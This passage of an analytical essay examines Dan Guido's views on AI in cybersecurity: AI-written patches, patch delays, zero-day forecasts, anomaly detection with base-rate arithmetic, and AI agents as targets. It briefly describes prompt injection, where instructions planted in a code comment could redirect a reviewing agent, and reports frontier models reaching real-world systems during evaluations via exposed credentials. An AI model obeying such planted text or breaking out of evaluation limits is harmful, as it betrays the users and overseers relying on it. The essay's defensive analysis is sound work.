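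The 26% is not a reliable estimate for patches in general, because six difficult vulnerabilities are a small sample and results differed widely among them. The models worked under cost limits and default settings, and 1Password acknowledged criticism that these may have held them back. In the AI Cyber Challenge, where systems could test and revise their patches, the finalists fixed most of the planted flaws they found. The study also does not show how often people would get the same fixes right the first time. Markovic's *Incomplete security patches show hackers where to look next* (2026) reports that a growing share of security fixes in general later turn out to be incomplete or possible to bypass.

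### GitHub's pilot and the wait for a release

GitHub, the code-hosting site owned by Microsoft, ran its own trial and reached a conclusion much like Guido's. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes how GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked, private reports for six open-source projects. One was ImageMagick, which processes image files, as does the library in the bank example.

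According to a news report in Chinese, 商傳媒's *開源維護者苦於抓漏 微軟攜手 GitHub 推修復建議試驗* (2026), a Microsoft model scanned the code, GitHub's security staff removed duplicates, and seven Microsoft researchers confirmed each remaining problem by hand and worked out a fix. The manual checks took about two days per project. An ImageMagick maintainer said that reading and understanding a security report, before starting on a fix, used to take 30 minutes to an hour. At that rate, reading even the 99 good reports would take 50 to 99 hours, and volunteers could not get through thousands of raw ones.

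Microsoft also has a commercial interest, since it announced a new version of its security model along with the results. Still, the pilot is evidence from outside Guido's firm that human checking can turn a large number of findings into reports that maintainers will act on. By November 15, maintainers had fixed 55 of the 99 vulnerabilities, but only 14 of those fixes had appeared in an official release, so most users could not yet install the rest.

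A finished patch can still take a long time to reach users. *How to fix a bug in a fix* (Silvanovich, 2026), a guide from Google's Project Zero team, lists testing, review by partners, delivery and activation among the remaining steps. A phone maker may need a mobile carrier to accept an update before shipping it, and a server may go on running the old code until someone restarts it. A model that writes perfect patches would shorten development and perhaps testing, but it wouldn't shorten the wait for a carrier to accept the update.

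The most serious case so far came from Patch the Planet. In a second post titled *Patch the Planet* (October 2026), OpenAI reported that Calif had used GPT-5.6 Sol to find a critical flaw in PHP, a language that runs many websites. The security company Wiz independently found the same flaw and a second one. According to the timeline in Kelley's *Speeding Up Patching* (2026), the finders reported the flaws in August and the patches came out on October 21, a day after the details leaked. Amazon had already detected an attempted exploit on October 17.

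Defenders had known about the flaws for around two months by then, so discovery was not what held them up. Some of the delay was deliberate, because OpenAI and its partners were preparing protections for websites before the announcement. But coordination on that scale takes time and means more people know about the flaws before they are announced. OpenAI has since developed a five-stage response plan based on the episode, which leaves maintainers to decide who learns of a flaw first, as Zorz (2026) explains in *AI-found bugs are expected to rise*.

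### Will the bottleneck last?

Guido's argument combines a shortage of skill with a shortage of time, and better models will affect the two differently.

The shortage of skill looks at least partly temporary. Trail of Bits has already automated the simplest triage and published plugins that let engineers hand patch development and checks for side effects to agents. Its engineers credited GPT-5.5-Cyber with good judgment about what to test and what was worth reporting, a more favorable assessment than Guido's remark that models "cannot understand the actual utility of the bugs they find." A model that can write exploits may also be able to test whether a bug is exploitable by attacking a faithful copy of the client's system, though building that copy is hard. A successful attack would show that the bug is exploitable, but a failed one would prove little, since a better attacker might succeed.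 Anthropic similarly advised 1Password to check patches by running them and to keep human experts as the final reviewers for now.

Newer models have since replaced both models in the FLAWED study and the ones Guido described in his talk. His claim that exploitability is "still a human process" described the spring of 2026, and anyone relying on it should ask for a new measurement.

The shortage of time is harder to remove. A maintainer of Netty, a networking library in GitHub's pilot, said that finding vulnerabilities was no longer the bottleneck and that fixing them depended entirely on maintainers' limited time. The maintainers of aiohttp, a Python library for web programs, wrote and merged fixes for eight privately reported issues within hours of hearing from Trail of Bits, but other projects have only one or two volunteers, who must understand every change before they accept responsibility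 for it. Better patches would make that review quicker, but removing it altogether would mean letting a model approve changes to the code, and OpenAI's own plan for Patch the Planet leaves that decision to maintainers.

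## Who gains and when: more zero-day attacks soon, a larger opportunity for defenders later

Guido said on a podcast called The Archive that he expected many more companies to face zero-day attacks within 12 months. He also thought that in the medium term AI offered defenders a much bigger opportunity than it offered attackers. The conversation probably took place in the spring of 2026, since he discusses Mythos, which Anthropic announced that April, and says DARPA's August 2025 contest was "last summer." His 12 months would therefore end in about the spring of 2027.

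### Zero-days for ordinary companies

Guido said in *Dan Guido on cybersecurity* that few companies have enemies who use zero-days against them. Attackers get into most of the others through reused passwords, misconfigured systems and social engineering (tricking people, for example with phishing messages). He credited his friend Alex Stamos, who used to run security at Facebook, with spreading this point. But he expected zero-days to reach many more companies as flaws pile up and more people become able to write exploits for them, and he thought none of those companies was prepared.

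He left out the economics. Attackers probably use an exploit sparingly if it took an expert months to build, because each use gives the software's maker a chance to notice the attack and patch the flaw. A gang with one working exploit for the image library would save it for a large bank. If a model could supply a replacement for a few hundred dollars, the gang could also use its exploit on a credit union with 30 employees.

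The forecast is hard to score because Guido did not say how many companies face zero-days now or how many would count as "many more." It could also come true without more zero-days, since a single one in a product that thousands of companies run would expose them all.

Stamos expected a longer bad period. In *Security leaders say the next two years are going to be 'insane'*, Otto (2026) interviewed him that March alongside Kevin Mandia, who founded the incident response firm Mandiant, and Morgan Adamski, a former US Cyber Command official. They said that AI was finding bugs faster than anyone could fix them, that exploit development was speeding up, and that most organizations weren't ready. Since Guido took part of his view from Stamos, Stamos's agreement with him is not independent support for the forecast.

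The security firm TrustedSec objected to the emphasis on zero-days. Its *Mythos memory loss and the part infosec keeps missing* accepts that Mythos is very good at finding bugs and useful for writing exploits, but warns that the industry fixates on the most dramatic new ability and overlooks what matters to most defenders. Guido's description of how attackers usually get in supports that warning. A company whose staff reuse passwords should fix that before it prepares for zero-days.

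### What attackers were doing by late 2026

The forecast's first months can be checked against regular statements from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported in September that software makers had issued patches at record rates since June, but that nobody had yet seen a comparable rise in attacks. By November 3, the Linux kernel project had patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in a month, but experts still saw no matching rise in exploitation, according to *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026).

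Three weeks later the NCSC announced "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that attackers had adopted agentic frameworks, software that lets AI agents work through an attack step by step. Developers originally built these frameworks for teams that test their own organization's defenses. The most prominent, Artex, was reportedly used in an incident at the European Commission in October, and the FBI warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups were using it. The NCSC named five other frameworks.

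Most of these attacks were not the kind Guido predicted. The NCSC said that none of the weaknesses were new and that the tools didn't let a typical attacker do anything that was impossible for them before. Its examples were a forgotten access key and an unprotected connection to a company's data, which an agent could now find in minutes. Ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly everything the agency had seen. Because an intruder with a leaked key doesn't need a software vulnerability, the NCSC could see more attacks without a matching rise in the exploitation of newly found flaws.

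During security evaluations over the summer, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real-world systems. Martin notes that most of them also got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed credentials. So the autumn evidence supports Guido's account of how most breaches happen more than his forecast that this was about to change.

Someone tried to exploit the PHP flaw of October 2026 before the patches came out. This example is closer to the forecast because PHP is so common that a single flaw in it threatens a great many ordinary companies, but it is still only one case.

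Dan Lorenc of Chainguard, a company that sells software it keeps patched, gave a stronger-sounding statistic on a podcast hosted by Bronsdon (2026), *Time to Exploit is Negative*. He said that the average time to exploit had fallen below zero. Time to exploit usually means the number of days between a flaw's disclosure or patch and its first known use in an attack, so a negative figure means that the attack came first. But a few very early attacks can pull the average below zero even if most flaws are exploited after the patch. For example, if attackers exploit nine flaws ten days after the patch and a tenth 200 days before it, the average is minus 11 days, although nine of the ten were not zero-days. The average also doesn't measure how many companies attackers hit, which is what Guido's forecast is about.

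The forecast has several months left, and models have kept improving. On December 1 the NCSC published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), after two models solved the hardest hacking test built by the UK's AI Security Institute. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that the test had no planted flaw, so the models had to find their own way in. The NCSC told organizations to reduce what they expose to the internet and to patch within hours. The test result makes the forecast more plausible than the autumn's attacks do, though it does not show that criminals have models this good. NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) also makes a longer-term forecast of AI-powered attacks on British critical infrastructure within two years.

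### Finding an intruder by what does not fit

Guido's second forecast is about detecting attacks. In *Dan Guido on AI*, he called the opportunity for defense "way bigger than offense." The reason given is that AI is good at matching patterns, so a company that fed all its data into an AI system would have a tremendous ability to spot activity that doesn't fit. The transcript doesn't separate the host's words from Guido's, so some of this reasoning could be the host's, although the site attributes all of it to Guido.

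This argument doesn't depend on patching, which he has said elsewhere overwhelms defenders, and it applies however the intruder got in. The bank cannot patch a zero-day in the image library, but it may notice what the attacker does next.

The newer system also differs from the signature-based detection he dismissed in 2023, which looks for known attacks. It would learn what is normal inside the company, which is much harder for an outsider to imitate. Suppose a clerk at the bank opens about 40 customer records a day, and one night the same account copies 30,000. No signature would match that, because the clerk is allowed to do each step, but it is clearly unusual.

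But harmless activity is often unusual too. The clerk may have been preparing records for an audit. Because attacks are rare, even an accurate system can raise mostly false alarms, which statisticians call the base-rate problem.

Suppose the bank's computers record a million events a day, such as logins and file transfers, and an intruder causes ten of them. A detector flags 90% of the intruder's events and wrongly flags one harmless event in a thousand. It raises nine true alarms and about 1,000 false ones, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred is real. If each alarm takes ten minutes to check, the bank needs 21 people working eight-hour days to check them all.

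| Detector's setting | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flags 90% of attack events and 1 in 1,000 harmless ones | 9 | 1,000 | 0.9% |
| Flags 90% of attack events and 1 in 10,000 harmless ones | 9 | 100 | 8% |
| Flags 30% of attack events and 1 in 100,000 harmless ones | 3 | 10 | 23% |

The last row is better for the bank than it looks, because the bank only has to catch the intruder once. A detector that misses 70% of individual events has a 3% chance of missing all ten (0.7 multiplied by itself ten times). The bank can therefore ignore weak signals, and 13 alarms a day is manageable.

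That calculation assumes that the detector's misses are independent, and a careful intruder would try to make sure they aren't. Someone who logs in with the clerk's real password during office hours and copies 50 records a day may look normal at every step. Clive Robinson made a similar objection in a comment on Bruce Schneier's blog, arguing that attackers can split their activity into small pieces and spread them over time until they can't be distinguished from normal activity.

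So far, attackers who use AI are not that careful. The NCSC found that the agentic frameworks search exhaustively, which makes them noisy and easy to detect. If an agent's attack on the bank produced 10,000 of the day's million events instead of ten, the first detector in the table would raise about 9,000 true alarms and 990 false ones, so about nine in ten alarms would be real. But Martin also reports the agency's warning that future frameworks may be built for stealth, in which case defenders would lose this advantage.

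AI could also help after an alarm by starting the investigation. A language model could look up whether the clerk's manager had asked for the records and whether an audit was due. If it correctly dismissed 99% of the 1,000 false alarms and kept all nine true ones, the bank's staff would have 19 alarms to check, about half of them real. The model can do this only if the requests and audit schedules exist in a form it can read. Guido included this condition when he spoke of a company with its data available and perhaps structured, but many companies don't meet it.

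### When defenders might catch up

Most other forecasters also expect attackers to gain first. *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (Guo, Potter and colleagues, 2025) reviewed research papers and real-world reports for each stage of attack and defense. It concluded that AI had so far influenced offense more than defense and would probably benefit attackers more in the short term. Within defense, it found that AI had advanced automation most in detecting threats and running security operations, and that companies had not widely used AI to triage and fix vulnerabilities. Guido is therefore placing his hopes in the part of defense where AI had already made the most progress.

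Daniel Miessler, a security writer, reached a similar view for similar reasons. Schneier's *Daniel Miessler on the AI Attack/Defense Balance* (2025) quotes and endorses his prediction that attackers would have the advantage for three to five years. Defenders would then gain it because they know their own systems from the inside, though less advanced defenders would wait much longer. Miessler thought language models were "nowhere near ready" to handle an entire company's context. Counting from October 2025, his prediction puts the shift between 2028 and 2030. Guido never said how long his "medium term" was, so the two may not disagree.

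Casey Ellis, who founded the bug bounty company Bugcrowd, disagrees. In *Offense Scales with Compute. Defense Scales with Committees* (Ellis, 2026), he argues that defense will not catch up on its current course, because the obstacle is institutional. An attacker can send out a thousand AI-generated exploits and profit if three work. A defender needs budgets, approvals and tests before changing anything, and a bad change can stop payroll or shut down a hospital.

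Dave Chismon, a senior official at the NCSC, made much the same case in September. Heaton (2026) explains in *Why AI defence will not cancel out AI attackers* that Chismon began with Halvar Flake's maxim that offensive problems are technical and defensive problems are political. An AI agent can test whether an attack works and try again, but it cannot persuade a manager to replace an old server. Flake also came up with the liquidity comparison that Guido used in his talk. Together, Flake's two remarks suggest that defenders could work through their backlog of old flaws, but only as fast as their organizations let them.

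Ellis's objection is weaker against detection than against patching. A system that only reads records changes nothing in the bank's live software, so it needs fewer approvals. But someone still has to act on an alarm, and acting on false ones causes disruption. If the first detector in the table locked an account at every alarm, it would disrupt the bank's staff about 1,000 times a day. Ellis warns that one overaggressive detection rule can bring down a call center. The bank could let the system act alone only where a mistake would do little harm, for instance by asking the clerk to log in again. People would still have to decide whether to disconnect a server, and each such decision would give a fast attacker more time.

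Ellis also doubts that the right data exists. He thinks AI defense concentrates on the newest layers of technology, while Chinese state hackers hide in forgotten routers and decades-old equipment. If such a device keeps no useful records, a pattern-matching system has no data to analyze. Guido's forecast is most convincing for a modern company with good records and the authority to act on them quickly. It gives little indication of when a hospital with 20-year-old machines would benefit.

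### AI agents as new targets

Defenders will also have more to defend. According to the Archive's description, the episode covers what happens when agents "dramatically increase the attack surface of the internet," meaning the number of places an attacker can try to get in. In *How we made Trail of Bits AI-Native (so far)*, Guido loosely estimated that 500,000 firms now write software that needs a security review, compared with 500 or perhaps 5,000 before. Coding agents also pull in software packages from many outside sources, and some packages contain malicious code.

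His firm handles that last problem without AI. Its computers block any package published less than seven days ago, because other people usually discover malicious ones within that time. Guido said the rule cost nothing and had saved the company as often as its strict endpoint detection software, which watches employees' computers for signs of an attack. The rule also delays security fixes by a week unless a company makes an exception for them, which is a drawback if vulnerabilities become easier to exploit.

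Guido had no such answer to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that an agent will read. An agent reviewing a client's code might follow a command planted in a comment. He listed the problem among his open questions and called the firm's current protections crude. The firm's prototype replaces the agent's normal command line with one that limits what the agent can do.

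Agents could also make intruders harder to spot. A detector can learn a bank clerk's working hours and habits, but an agent using the clerk's account may work all night and open thousands of records for legitimate reasons. The bank would have to record which actions came from the agent and who requested them.

### Who gets the strongest models

In 2023 Guido doubted that limits on AI models could hold back attackers, but by 2026 he was benefiting from such a limit. He told the AI Council audience that access to Mythos and OpenAI's cyber model let his firm find bugs and give instructions that many competitors could not, and that this was hard to replicate. If he is right, restricting access to these models also denies attackers something useful.

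The two positions are compatible. His 2023 argument was mainly about models that anyone could use or download. A company that keeps a model on its own servers and checks who uses it has more control, at least until someone releases an equally good open model. For this reason, Guo and colleagues recommend giving defenders early access, which they think could help shift the balance toward defense.

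The NCSC found that attackers in autumn 2026 ran their frameworks on cheap open models or on access bought from illegal resellers, so restrictions on the best models did not stop them from doing ordinary damage. But the agency also found that they exploited only familiar weaknesses. The restrictions may have delayed more advanced attacks, or the attackers may not have needed anything better.

A head start helps the public only if those who have it use it to protect other people. Most of the companies in Guido's zero-day forecast will never get a cyber model, and they depend on firms like his to fix the software they use. Guido told Risky Bulletin that Patch the Planet also worked to improve how projects design and develop their software. Those improvements could prevent future flaws, including ones that attackers would otherwise find with a model.

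Access to AI models matters less for the medium-term opportunity Guido described for defenders. To recognize an intruder, a bank needs good records of its own normal activity, and an attacker cannot get those by downloading a better model. An attacker who breaks in and reads the records could also learn what normal activity looks like, so the bank would have to protect them as carefully as it protects customers' money.
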